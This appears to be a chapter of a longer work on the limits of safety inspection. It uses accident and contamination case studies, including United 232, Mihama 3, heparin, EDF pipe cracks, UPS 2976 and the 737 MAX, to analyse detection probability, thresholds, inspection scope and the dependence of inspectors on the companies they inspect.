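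United suggested that the crack might have been too tightly closed for the oil to enter. Manufacturers strengthen titanium parts by bombarding them with small shot, which compresses the surface and could in theory press a crack shut. The NTSB rejected this explanation. Experts told it that the treatment makes little difference if done before a crack forms. United looked for treated parts with large cracks that the oil could not reveal, but found only parts with small ones. Chemists also found two compounds used in the inspection oil on the broken surface, which showed that the oil had entered the crack the inspector failed to report.

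Investigators could not establish why the inspector missed the crack, but they listed several possibilities. The disk hung from a cable during the inspection, and he may not have turned it to prepare and view the part of the bore behind the cable. Powder may have fallen from the cable and covered the crack. Or he may not have looked at the bore carefully enough. United's instructions identified the bore as a critical area, but inspectors hardly ever saw signs of cracks there and often saw them near the edge of these disks.

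United's inspection programme complied with federal rules, and its training was similar to that of other airlines. The NTSB was more concerned about how the whole industry organised the work. Inspectors generally worked alone with very little supervision, and hardly anything was in place to catch their mistakes. In its probable cause statement, the NTSB blamed United's inspection and quality control procedures for taking too little account of human limitations. It wanted the FAA to support research into automated inspection and to encourage a "second set of eyes" for critical parts, although a second inspection is a safeguard only if it does not fail for the same reasons as the first.

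Six clean inspections were weaker evidence of a sound disk than they might seem. If each had an independent 80% chance of finding a crack, all six would miss it only about once in 16,000 times. But the crack was growing, so the earliest inspections were looking for something much smaller and provide little evidence. The NTSB believed the crack would normally have been detectable at several inspections before the last, although the unusual metal around it may have made it harder to see. The misses also may not have been independent. If inspectors hung the disk the same way each time, or all thought of the bore as a place where cracks don't occur, they could all have missed it for the same reason.

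### Signals that inspectors explained away

Inspectors can also see a signal and decide it is harmless. On 13 February 2018, United Airlines flight 1175, a Boeing 777, was approaching Honolulu when a fan blade in its right engine snapped. Most of the engine's inlet and outer covers came off, but the pilots landed and nobody was hurt. The blade was hollow, and a fatigue crack had started on its inner wall, where penetrant could not reach.

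The engine's manufacturer, Pratt & Whitney, looked for such cracks by painting a blade and making it vibrate with sound. The sides of any crack would rub together and warm up, and a thermal camera would record the warm spot. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Incident Final Report*, images of this blade from March 2010 showed a small indication where it later broke, and images from July 2015 showed a larger one in the same place. Both times the inspectors blamed a flaw in the paint, and in 2015 the inspector wrote "paint" in the record. The blade went back into service and made 1,464 more flights.

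A flaw in the paint was a reasonable guess in 2010 but a worse one in 2015, because a paint flaw would be unlikely to reappear in the same place and look larger. The inspector could have repainted the blade and repeated the test, or sent it to an engineer, who could have had it examined with ultrasound or X-rays.

The inspectors had good reason to distrust the camera. Afternoon sun through the inspection room's windows produced ghost images. In summer, workers from the hot factory floor came in to cool down, and the camera recorded their body heat. People who see many false signals learn that most signals are false. That lesson may have been accurate, but it did not help the inspectors recognise the rare signal that came from a crack.

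They also had little way of finding out when they were wrong. When the 2015 inspector rejected a blade, he passed it to the engineers and never heard whether it was cracked. If he accepted a cracked one, he would find out only if it broke. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 500 spots that look like a paint flaw is really a crack. An inspector who always writes "paint" would be right 499 times out of 500, and would probably go on believing that such spots are always paint.

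The two inspectors had each received about 40 hours of on-the-job training. The industry's certification for ultrasonic inspection required 40 hours in a classroom and 1,600 hours of practical experience. Pratt & Whitney avoided such requirements by classifying its method as a "new and emerging technology". It still classified the method that way in 2018, when it had used it for some 13 years and inspected more than 9,000 blades. The company offered a course, but managers did not let these inspectors attend because there was a backlog of blades to clear. The NTSB named the classification and the resulting lack of training as the probable cause of the failure, and the lack of feedback as a contributing factor.

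Pratt & Whitney then reviewed its records for all 9,606 blades of this type that it had inspected. On 20 February 2021, a blade of the same type broke on United flight 328, another Boeing 777, a few minutes after it left Denver for Honolulu. Large pieces of the engine's cover fell on the suburb of Broomfield, but again the aircraft landed safely and nobody was hurt. Pratt & Whitney had inspected this blade in 2016, and its staff had attributed indications in the images to camera noise or contamination. The 2018 review included those images, and the blade stayed in service. Re-examining an old image can correct a careless reading, but only a new test of the blade can resolve an ambiguous signal.

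Staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio also explained away a warning when they misread boric acid deposits left by a dangerous leak.

### Why inspectors don't report everything

Inspectors could avoid such mistakes by treating every odd signal as a crack, but they would then reject many sound parts. Suppose an instrument's readings average 0 on sound metal and 2.5 on cracks of a certain size. Both kinds of reading follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap. Inspectors check 10,000 places, ten of which are cracked, and report every reading above some threshold. The table shows what they can expect at three thresholds.

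| Threshold | Cracks found, out of 10 | False calls | Share of reports that are real cracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 1,585 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 6.9 | 227 | 3% |
| 3 | 3.1 | 13 | 19% |

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, inspectors need an instrument that distinguishes cracks from sound metal more clearly, or a second test that responds to something different. Even at the highest threshold in the table, about four reports in five are false because there is so much more sound metal than cracked metal.

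A probability of detection (POD) means little without the rate of false calls, because an inspector who reported a crack everywhere would have a POD of 100%. Berens and Hovey left false calls out of their 1981 analysis because they considered missed cracks more serious, so their curves for "Have Cracks, Will Travel" do not show how many sound places inspectors reported as cracked.

The best threshold depends on how common cracks are and on what each kind of error costs. If p is the share of places that are cracked, an inspector should report a reading when

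(chance of the reading from a crack) / (chance of it from sound metal) > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false call)/(cost of a miss)

In the example, p is one in 1,000. If a miss is 1,000 times as costly as a false call, the best threshold is about 1.25, and inspectors find 89% of the cracks. If they treat the two errors as equally costly, the threshold rises to about 4 and they find only 7%. No airline would say that scrapping a sound part is as bad as losing an aircraft, but an inspector with a backlog can easily start to weigh the errors by the trouble they cause him. A false call causes delay and expense the same week, while a missed crack may cause no trouble for years, if ever.

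### Searching for something that is hardly ever there

The same formula predicts that searchers will become more reluctant to report a fault as faults become rarer. The psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) by asking volunteers to look for tools in pictures of objects on a cluttered background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained a tool, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

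Some of these misses may have come from pressing the wrong button. People who rarely see a target get used to pressing "no" quickly, and may realise too late that they have just seen one. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let volunteers correct their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then used harder pictures, similar to X-rays of luggage, and found that people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. The harder pictures are probably a better comparison for inspectors, since a faint line in a disk is hard to see.

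Results with professionals have been mixed. Gur and colleagues (2003) had 14 radiologists and trainees read chest images in a laboratory, and varied the share that showed a given abnormality from 2% to 28%. They found no significant effect on accuracy, but they measured accuracy by how well the readers could tell abnormal images from normal ones across all possible thresholds. If rarity only makes readers raise their threshold for calling an image abnormal, that measure will hardly change, even though they miss more abnormalities.

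Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine screening, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, since people in a test also know that someone is checking their answers.

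Wolfe and colleagues (2013) found the same effect in 125 newly trained airport security officers, who were better at finding threats in simulated bags when half of the bags contained one than when no more than one in 20 did. The officers also got better at finding rare threats after a session in which threats were common and they were told whether each answer was right, a kind of feedback that the inspectors at Pratt & Whitney didn't have.

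None of these experiments involved aircraft parts, but the fan disk of flight 232 fits the pattern, because inspectors hardly ever saw cracks in the bore. The experiments also cast doubt on POD trials, in which cracks are common and inspectors know they are being tested. Suppose inspectors miss 12% of cracks in a trial and 30% at work, the same rates at which the radiologists missed cancers. If one part in ten is cracked and inspectors examine the whole of each part, the trial result implies that 1.3% of the parts that pass are cracked, when the true figure is 3.2%.

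## Faults that the inspection was never set up to find

These detection rates apply to faults that inspectors were asked to look for. An inspection can detect every one of those faults and still pass a part that is unsafe because of a different kind of fault.

Suppose an aircraft part has a 10% chance of a crack and, independently, a 3% chance of hidden corrosion. The chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.9 × 0.97, or 12.7%. Inspectors check the whole part for cracks with a method that never misses one, and find none. The chance of a crack is now zero, but the chance of corrosion is still 3%, and more crack checks would not change it. If the inspectors instead had 60% coverage and a POD of 80%, a clean result would leave a 5.5% chance of a crack and an 8.3% chance of at least one fault, but someone who had never thought of corrosion would take the total risk to be 5.5%.

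A factory that makes parts without cracks may also be careful about corrosion, so a clean crack check can be weak evidence about corrosion as well. But someone who knows the tests can choose a fault that those tests will not reveal.

An inspection can miss a fault because it covers the wrong place, tests for a different kind of fault, or happens before the fault has developed.

### A pipe missing from the list

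On 9 August 2004, a pipe burst in the turbine building of Mihama 3, a nuclear reactor in western Japan. About 885 tonnes of hot water and steam escaped. The water was not radioactive and the reactor shut down safely, but 105 workers were in the building, preparing for a periodic inspection due to start five days later. The steam and hot water killed five of them and injured six.

The pipe that ruptured at Mihama Unit 3 had a wall 10 mm thick when the reactor started commercial operation in December 1976. Technical standards required at least 4.7 mm. After the accident, the thinnest part measured 0.4 mm, according to *Secondary Piping Rupture Accident at Mihama Power Station, Unit 3* (2005), the final report by NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator at the time. Flowing water had gradually worn and dissolved the steel just downstream of an orifice, a plate with a hole, which narrows the pipe so operators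 can measure the flow.

Engineers already knew about this kind of damage. A similar pipe had burst at the Surry plant in the United States in 1986, and in 1990 Mihama's owner, Kansai Electric Power (KEPCO), adopted guidelines on which pipes to measure and where. The guidelines included the section downstream of a flow-measuring orifice.

KEPCO hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which had designed the plant, to carry out the inspections. Mitsubishi had also drafted the guidelines, but its draft left out flow-measuring orifices, which KEPCO later added to the guidelines. One experienced Mitsubishi employee drew up the inspection plans, and nobody effectively checked them against the final guidelines. As a result, the lists omitted 42 locations at 11 reactors, including three at Mihama 3, one of which burst. KEPCO checked the lists, where a missing entry is hard to notice, but did not adequately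 check the pipe drawings behind them.

The pipe lost 9.6 mm in 185,700 hours of operation. At a steady rate, it would have been too thin (below 4.7 mm) after roughly 102,500 hours, or around 1992. The reactor then ran for another 12 years while contractors measured other pipes. They would not have needed an especially sensitive instrument to find the problem. After the accident, NISA reviewed the guidelines and judged that the prescribed measuring area, together with the usual detailed follow-up, was good enough to track thinning.

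People at all three companies had come across such omissions before. Mitsubishi corrected ten of them by 1995 without telling KEPCO. In 1997 Nihon Arm, a KEPCO subsidiary that had taken over the work, reported that the same section was missing from the list for another reactor, Takahama 4. The trade publication NS Energy reports that the KEPCO employee who received this notice did not pass it to a superior. In 2003 Nihon Arm discovered the omission at Mihama 3 while correcting its drawings. It added the section to the list and proposed measuring it at the next periodic inspection, which was due to start five days after the pipe burst. Neither contractor properly investigated why places were missing or whether similar ones needed checking at once.

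KEPCO had meanwhile become more confident about its pipes. The Japan Times' *Kepco pipe safety report approved by state in '00* (2004) quotes a report in which the company said it had measured many spots, now understood how the pipes corroded, and had therefore "set a more economical inspection standard". The government certified the report as "appropriate". The measurements may have been accurate, but they covered only the places on the inspection lists.

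### Tests that measured something else

Starting in late 2007, American patients given heparin, a blood thinner extracted from pig intestines, had sudden drops in blood pressure and difficulty breathing. Many were on kidney dialysis. The supplier, Baxter, began recalling its heparin in January 2008. The FDA received reports of dozens of deaths after such reactions but could not establish how many the drug had caused.

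In March 2008 chemists identified a contaminant in heparin, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), which is a chemically altered form of a sugar chain found in animal cartilage. It made up about a fifth of some samples, yet the heparin had passed the standard tests. The most important test measured potency by adding the drug to sheep plasma and comparing its effect on clotting with that of a reference sample of heparin. OSCS also slows clotting, though less strongly. USP required at least 140 units of activity per milligram. If genuine heparin has, say, 170 units and the contaminant has 40, a mixture with 20% contaminant has 0.8 × 170 + 0.2 × 40 = 144 units, and passes.

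Tests for things like protein, moisture and heavy metals did not detect OSCS either. More precise measurements would not have helped much, because the laboratory was measuring an effect that heparin shares with other substances.

OSCS is not known to occur in nature, and it was much cheaper than heparin. FDA officials suspected that someone in the Chinese supply chain had added it deliberately, but nobody identified the culprit. A published test is poor protection against deliberate cheating, because the cheater can look for a cheap substance that passes it.

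In 2008 USP added two tests that distinguish OSCS from heparin. Nuclear magnetic resonance produces a spectrum of the molecules in the sample, and capillary electrophoresis separates molecules by how they move in an electric field. In 2009 USP also replaced the sheep plasma test with one that measures heparin's effect on particular clotting factors, an effect to which OSCS contributes very little. A cheat could evade a test for OSCS alone by using a different adulterant. The spectrum probably widens the scope of inspection most, because analysts compare it with the spectrum of genuine heparin and may notice an extra peak even if it comes from a substance that nobody has thought of.

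The contamination of valsartan, a blood pressure medicine, was an accident. Around 2012 its Chinese manufacturer, Zhejiang Huahai, changed the way it made the active ingredient. The new process used a solvent that can release dimethylamine, and it used sodium nitrite to destroy a leftover reagent. Dimethylamine and nitrite can react to form N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a probable human carcinogen from the nitrosamine family.

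The standard purity tests measured the amount of valsartan, its expected by-products and leftover solvents. Under international guidelines, manufacturers had to report ordinary impurities in a drug taken at this dose if they reached 0.05%. The FDA later measured about 16 micrograms of NDMA in some tablets containing 320 milligrams of valsartan, or 0.005%, a tenth of that threshold. That amount was more than 160 times the 96 nanograms a day that the FDA came to consider acceptable.

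The guidelines did call for lower limits on unusually toxic impurities. *Background on cases of sartans with N-nitrosamine impurities*, Spinei's 2019 presentation for the European Medicines Agency (EMA), notes that one guideline placed all nitrosamines in a "cohort of concern". But a laboratory would look for such traces only if someone suspected they were there. EMA's *European regulators make recommendations drawing on lessons learnt from presence of nitrosamines* acknowledges that nobody had previously recognised nitrosamines as potential impurities in valsartan and related drugs.

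The impurity was discovered partly by luck, when a customer testing the ingredient for leftover solvents noticed a peak it could not explain. According to O'Donnell (2019), in *Incident Management*, EMA learned on 25 June 2018 that Zhejiang Huahai had warned its customers about an unknown impurity that could damage DNA. The risk to each patient was small. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose from the affected batches every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer among them.

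Regulators then published more sensitive tests, set limits for nitrosamines, and told manufacturers to check whether their processes could form these chemicals. The last measure addresses the cause most directly, since Spinei traces the contamination to the choice of materials and reaction steps. Chemists had known for decades that amines and nitrite can form nitrosamines, so someone asking what the new process could produce might have predicted the problem before the first batch. The heparin contamination would have been much harder to predict, because the contaminant had nothing to do with how heparin is made.

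### Cracks that French inspectors were not expecting

Before 2021, EDF, the state-owned company that runs France's nuclear power plants, checked pipes mainly for cracks with a different cause from those it found that year. ARCEA/GAENA's *Fiche N° 65* (2023), a fact sheet from an association of retired nuclear staff, reports that ultrasonic checks in October 2021 produced notable signals close to welds at the Civaux 1 reactor, which was shut down for its ten-yearly inspection. Some of the pipes belonged to the safety injection system, which pumps water into the reactor in an emergency. EDF (2022) describes signals on all four lines of that system, near two welds on either side of a bend. EDF cut out the sections, and laboratory examination revealed stress corrosion, cracking caused by tension in the metal combined with contact with the water. The previous ten-yearly inspection, in 2011, had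 found no defects there.

EDF had designed the earlier ultrasonic checks to find thermal fatigue, cracking caused by repeated heating and cooling. It had good reason to, since thermal fatigue had caused a leak in another system at Civaux 1 in 1998. Engineers believed the stainless steel in these pipes was highly resistant to stress corrosion in the water of this kind of reactor.

After the discovery, EDF reviewed records of earlier checks at its other reactors and found signals that inspectors had classified as spurious echoes. This was a plausible explanation, because welds and changes in a pipe's shape also reflect ultrasound. Like the inspectors who attributed a fan blade's warm spot to a paint flaw, these inspectors were choosing between a harmless cause they knew well and a crack they had no reason to expect. The checks' scope was too narrow, which made inspectors more likely to misread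 the signals that the equipment did detect.

EDF then ranked the welds for examination by how likely it thought stress corrosion was. It considered one line at Penly 1 unlikely to be affected because of its layout. In early 2023, laboratory examination of a weld from that line revealed a crack up to 23 mm deep in a 27 mm wall, running about a quarter of the way round the pipe. Workers had repaired the weld twice during construction, which can leave extra stress in the metal. EDF's new scope had also left out such repairs, an important cause of the cracking.

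EDF replaced many of the pipes, and a second EDF presentation (2022) lists replacement welding as finished at five reactors and under way at six others. EDF also developed a more advanced ultrasonic method, which records the signals so that analysts can process and replay them. According to ARCEA/GAENA's fact sheet, this method detects smaller defects reliably and unambiguously. IRSN, the regulator's technical adviser, was more cautious in its presentation *Corrosion sous contrainte affectant les réacteurs EDF* (2023). It reported that some zones remained uncovered or impossible to analyse, for example because of surface condition or high noise, and that the nature of some echoes was still in doubt. It recommended an additional inspection method in doubtful cases.

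According to the French regulator ASNR, EDF had found more than 80 significant cracks by 2026, some of which raised doubts about the strength of the pipes. ASNR nevertheless considers the situation under control. Its predecessor, ASN, noted in its report for 2024 that the problem did not seem to affect foreign reactors of this type on such a scale.

French reactors are technically similar, which gives EDF and the regulator a lot of relevant experience. ASNR (2026) warns that this similarity also increases the risk from a generic fault in design, manufacture or maintenance, because the fault could affect every reactor. Using one inspection procedure throughout a fleet probably carries the same kind of risk, because clean results from many reactors can all depend on the same mistaken assumption.

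### A detailed inspection that was not yet due

On 4 November 2025, UPS flight 2976, an MD-11 cargo aircraft, was taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, when its left engine tore away along with the pylon, the structure that attaches the engine to the wing. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. The findings so far are provisional. In May 2026, the chair of the NTSB (2026) said the agency hoped to finish its final report by May 2027.

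At the back of the pylon, two metal eyes called lugs held a spherical bearing, and a bolt through the bearing connected them to the wing. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes fatigue cracks in both lugs. In January 2026, NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* added that the bearing's outer ring had broken in two. Fatigue cracks had started all around a groove on the ring's inner surface and covered about 75% of the broken surface. Aviation Week's coverage of the hearing, *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026), explains that a broken ring can change how the lugs share the load and cause them to crack.

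The aircraft had made 21,043 flights. A special detailed inspection of the lugs was due at 29,200, so nobody had done one. Mechanics had last inspected the mount visually in October 2021, and UPS required this only every six years. They had also lubricated the bearing 17 days before the crash.

Detailed inspections of the lugs were originally due at 19,900 flights. In 2014 Boeing, which had taken over the MD-11's manufacturer, applied to raise the figure to 29,260 based on a calculation of fatigue life, and the FAA approved. Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*, reports that the change let airlines do more major maintenance at once and keep aircraft out of service for less time. Under the old schedule, mechanics would have inspected the lugs at least 1,143 flights before the crash. They might have found cracks, depending on when the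 cracks started and how fast they grew.

Even the old schedule would have been too late for another MD-11, on which a maintenance company found a broken bearing ring and a cracked lug in 2007 after only 6,058 flights. Boeing concluded that this was not a safety issue because the second lug would hold the engine if the first failed. An FAA adviser testified that information about the cracked lug never entered the process that Boeing and the FAA used to assess such risks. The NTSB has since found ten earlier bearing failures. Operators had reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two to both.

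UPS's visual inspections also left out a type of fault. In 2008 Boeing told airlines that existing inspections were sufficient to detect a completely broken ring, and it added a check to the maintenance manual for whether the ring was sticking out of the lugs. But according to Funk, Boeing did not add this check to the approved maintenance schedule, and UPS did not require it. An executive at the company that maintained the aircraft wrote that UPS had asked its mechanics to check for corrosion, not for signs of bearing failure. After the crash, UPS inspected its MD-11s and found broken rings on three of them.

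The timing of inspections can matter more than POD. Suppose damage can start at any time and becomes visible W months before a part breaks, and inspectors look every T months, where T is longer than W. The chance that an inspection falls between the first visible damage and the break is W/T. If the damage is visible for 18 months (an invented figure) and inspections are 72 months apart, the chance is 25%. In the other 75% of failures, no inspection will take place while the damage is visible. Better instruments help only if they make damage visible earlier. Inspecting every 18 months would give inspectors at least one chance to find each fault.

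Replacing parts on a fixed schedule reduces the need to find damage in time. In May 2026, the FAA allowed MD-11s to fly again under a plan in which operators replace the bearings every 4,000 flights.

### How scopes are chosen

Past failures determine much of what inspectors look for. KEPCO wrote its guidelines after the accident at Surry, EDF looked for thermal fatigue because such fatigue had already cracked pipes, and USP added its heparin tests after patients died. Experience is often a good guide. When NISA compared KEPCO's guidelines with measurements from plants across Japan, it found that pipes had thinned more slowly than the guidelines assumed at all but a few locations. But experience is less useful when a manufacturer changes its process, or when a company dismisses an early failure as harmless.

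Access and cost also limit what inspectors can check. According to Funk, problems with the MD-11's bearings are hard to spot without removing the engine. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, deposits hid some of the nozzles that inspectors were supposed to examine. Some tests, such as those for sterility, destroy what they examine.

Inspecting mainly the places thought to be high-risk can bias later choices about where to look. Inspectors record more faults in the places they check, so those places seem to deserve more attention, while faults elsewhere go unrecorded until something breaks. One remedy is to inspect some of the places that seem safe as well. KEPCO's guidelines required operators to measure about 25% of the lower-risk locations every ten years. Most had thinned less than the high-risk ones, but NISA found that some were thinning just as much.

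After the Mihama accident, *NISA's Interim Report into Mihama-3 Accident*, an article in Nuke Info Tokyo, a newsletter critical of nuclear power, argued that operators should regularly inspect the full length of the piping. The usual reply is that every inspection needs a limited scope. Nobody can list every possible fault. Each additional check costs money and produces more false alarms, and some checks expose workers to radiation.

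Gaining access to a part can cause the damage that inspectors are trying to prevent. In 1979 an engine and its pylon came off a DC-10 during takeoff from Chicago, and the crash killed 273 people. American Airlines mechanics had earlier removed the pylon to replace its spherical bearings. They used a forklift to handle the engine and pylon as one unit, which cracked the rear mount.

These are good reasons to leave some places unexamined, but they are not evidence that those places are sound. They also do not excuse the omission at Mihama, because KEPCO had decided to inspect the category of pipe that included the section that burst. Companies can find such omissions without measuring any more pipe. Hosokawa's *A running report on the Mihama-3 accident* describes how the operator of another Japanese reactor, Tsuruga 2, worked with Mitsubishi in December 2000 to compare its inspection handbook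 with a map of the actual piping. More than three years before the pipe burst at Mihama, they found that the handbook left out the section downstream of the corresponding orifice.

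## Inspectors who depend on the company they inspect

The inspection plans that left out the pipe that later burst at Mihama came from the company that had designed the plant. Such arrangements are common because designers, manufacturers and operators know their own equipment best, but the arrangements also give the inspected company some control over the result.

A company can choose the evidence inspectors see. Cutter sent records to the government for only the vaccine lots it wanted to sell, and the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant described its own inspections to the NRC. A company can also employ or pay the inspectors, who then have a reason to keep it satisfied. If it knows the date of a visit, it can clean up beforehand. AI developers have a similar influence when they decide what outside auditors may examine. None of this requires fraud, because an engineer with a deadline can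 sincerely read an ambiguous result in the company's favour.

Inspectors find a fault with probability cd, the product of coverage and POD. If the company keeps a share h of those findings out of the report, the chance that a fault is both found and reported falls to cd(1 − h), which replaces cd in the formula for the remaining risk. In the earlier example, one part in ten was cracked and a clean result left a risk of 5.5%. If h is one half, the risk rises to 7.8%. With the same h, even inspectors who examined everything and never missed a crack would leave a risk of 5.3%, almost as much as the original inspectors left with incomplete coverage and an imperfect method when all their findings were reported.

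Outsiders can estimate coverage from the inspection plan and POD from trials, but they usually cannot measure h, which may be highest for the faults that matter most because those are often the most expensive to fix.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

American law lets the FAA delegate examinations, tests and inspections to qualified private individuals. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA allowed a unit inside Boeing to approve parts of Boeing's own designs. The unit's members were Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA. The FAA office that supervised them was also responsible for the certification work the agency had not delegated.

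In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, an updated version of an older airliner. Two of them crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The most detailed account of the certification is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation. Four months before certification, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing.

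The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. In some steep manoeuvres, this tended to push the nose up, and the control column did not resist the pilot's pull as smoothly as the rules required. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle between the nose and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that crashed, a sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

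Boeing originally designed MCAS to work only at high speed, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and to move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

The new limit made the pilots' reaction time more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would have stopped after about two seconds under the old limit but could continue for nine under the new one. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, when the stabiliser would have moved only 1.1 degrees. If a pilot took ten seconds, the stabiliser would move the full 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could then activate again.

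Boeing had evidence that some pilots would be slower. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned the finding repeatedly in internal documents. No specific rule required it to tell the FAA, and it never did so, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

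After the second crash, the FAA asked a panel of 28 specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former head of the NTSB, chaired the panel, which was called the Joint Authorities Technical Review. In its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel said it could find no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times, which was the source of the four seconds. Test pilots know which malfunction is coming and how to respond, whereas pilots on a routine flight don't expect one. Inspectors in crack-detection trials are likewise more alert to faults than they would be in routine work.

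The panel also found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments as MCAS changed. In one calculation, Boeing had to show that the probability of a hazardous MCAS failure was no more than one in ten million. To reach that figure, it multiplied the chance of the failure by one in 1,000, its estimate of the chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of flight conditions. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 could therefore meet the target. The panel noted that this was not the industry's standard approach, and that the guidance Boeing had taken the one in 1,000 figure from was meant for choosing flight tests.

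### What the FAA's reviewers saw

The FAA initially kept responsibility for approving two safety analyses that dealt with MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated its approval to Boeing's unit. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later.

FAA staff also knew that MCAS existed, but according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing had given the information in fragments to separate groups within the agency, which made it hard for anyone to see what the system could do. The FAA and manufacturers work through difficult design questions in documents called issue papers. The FAA and Boeing wrote 88 of these for the MAX, none of them about MCAS. The panel thought that the FAA would probably have required one if its technical staff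 had known the details, and that the paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, so it had a commercial reason to keep MCAS from attracting attention. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". They planned to keep using the name internally but to describe MCAS to outsiders, including the FAA, as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. They agreed to check the plan with one of the Boeing employees whose job was to represent the FAA, and that employee approved it.

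On the morning of 30 March 2016, managers approved the stronger version of MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an FAA official asking permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who had not heard about the redesign, agreed. The House investigators could not determine whether the chief technical pilot had known about the redesign. Because MCAS was removed from the manual, the FAA board that decides how much training pilots need was not fully aware of it and could not judge whether pilots needed training on it.

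Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee in 2020 that its employees had repeatedly disclosed the system to the FAA by name and had described it as new. It also said it had told regulators about the wider range of speeds on numerous occasions, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version in flight tests. The committee accepted that Boeing had provided information about MCAS, including some that described it as new, but objected to how Boeing had presented the system overall. The two accounts are compatible, since an agency can receive every fact about a system without anyone there putting the facts together.

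The two investigations differ more on the cause. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" and described the FAA as captured by Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review emphasised poor communication and understaffing. The FAA office that supervised Boeing may have had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience with key technical aspects of the MAX. The panel also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work. It concluded that the FAA had been unable to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work on MCAS was adequate.

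Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. Even if it did, that is a weak defence. The panel warned that the rules are less likely to cover everything that can go wrong as aircraft systems become more complex.

### Missing bolts and missing paperwork

On 5 January 2024, a few minutes after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 took off from Portland, Oregon, a panel blew out of the side of the Boeing 737-9. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening that some airlines use as an emergency exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries. NTSB investigators found that during a repair at Boeing's factory, workers had removed the four bolts that held the plug in place and nobody had put them back, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

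Boeing's procedures allowed only certain technicians to open or close a door plug, but none of them was at work when someone closed the one that blew out. According to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, the workers did not properly document the job, so no quality inspector checked it. Missing bolts would have been easy to see before the plug was covered, so the probability of detection (POD) in the formula was probably close to one. But coverage was zero, because the factory's inspectors relied on production staff to record what needed inspecting.

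The NTSB blamed the accident mainly on Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight. AVweb's *NTSB Cites Boeing, FAA Shortcomings In Alaska Door Plug Final Report* lists the FAA's inadequate oversight and audit processes among the contributing factors. An auditor making occasional factory visits was very unlikely to catch four missing bolts on one aircraft, but could have noticed that workers often failed to record the parts they removed. Broderick writes in *Alaska Flight 1282 Probe Spotlights Boeing And FAA Shortcomings* that both Boeing and the FAA knew of chronic problems at the company before the accident. If so, the audits failed more because the FAA did not make sure that Boeing fixed the problems than because auditors missed them.

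Fox Business' *NTSB blames Boeing, FAA in terrifying Alaska Airlines door blowout* reports that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called the FAA the "absolute last barrier of defense". A last barrier is of little use unless it can catch what the earlier ones miss, and FAA auditors who mostly read Boeing's records would have the same blind spot as Boeing's inspectors. FLYING's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure* reports that the NTSB recommended, among other changes, that the FAA strengthen its surveillance of manufacturing and that Boeing do more to track the parts its workers remove.

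Delegation has survived both scandals in a more restricted form. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it inside large manufacturers, and forbids companies to interfere with their work. The FAA also took back the final check before delivery of each new 737 MAX in 2019 and each new 787 in 2022. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years, and that September it returned part of the final check to the company. FAA and Boeing staff now issue the certificates for these aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would let its inspectors spend more time watching production.

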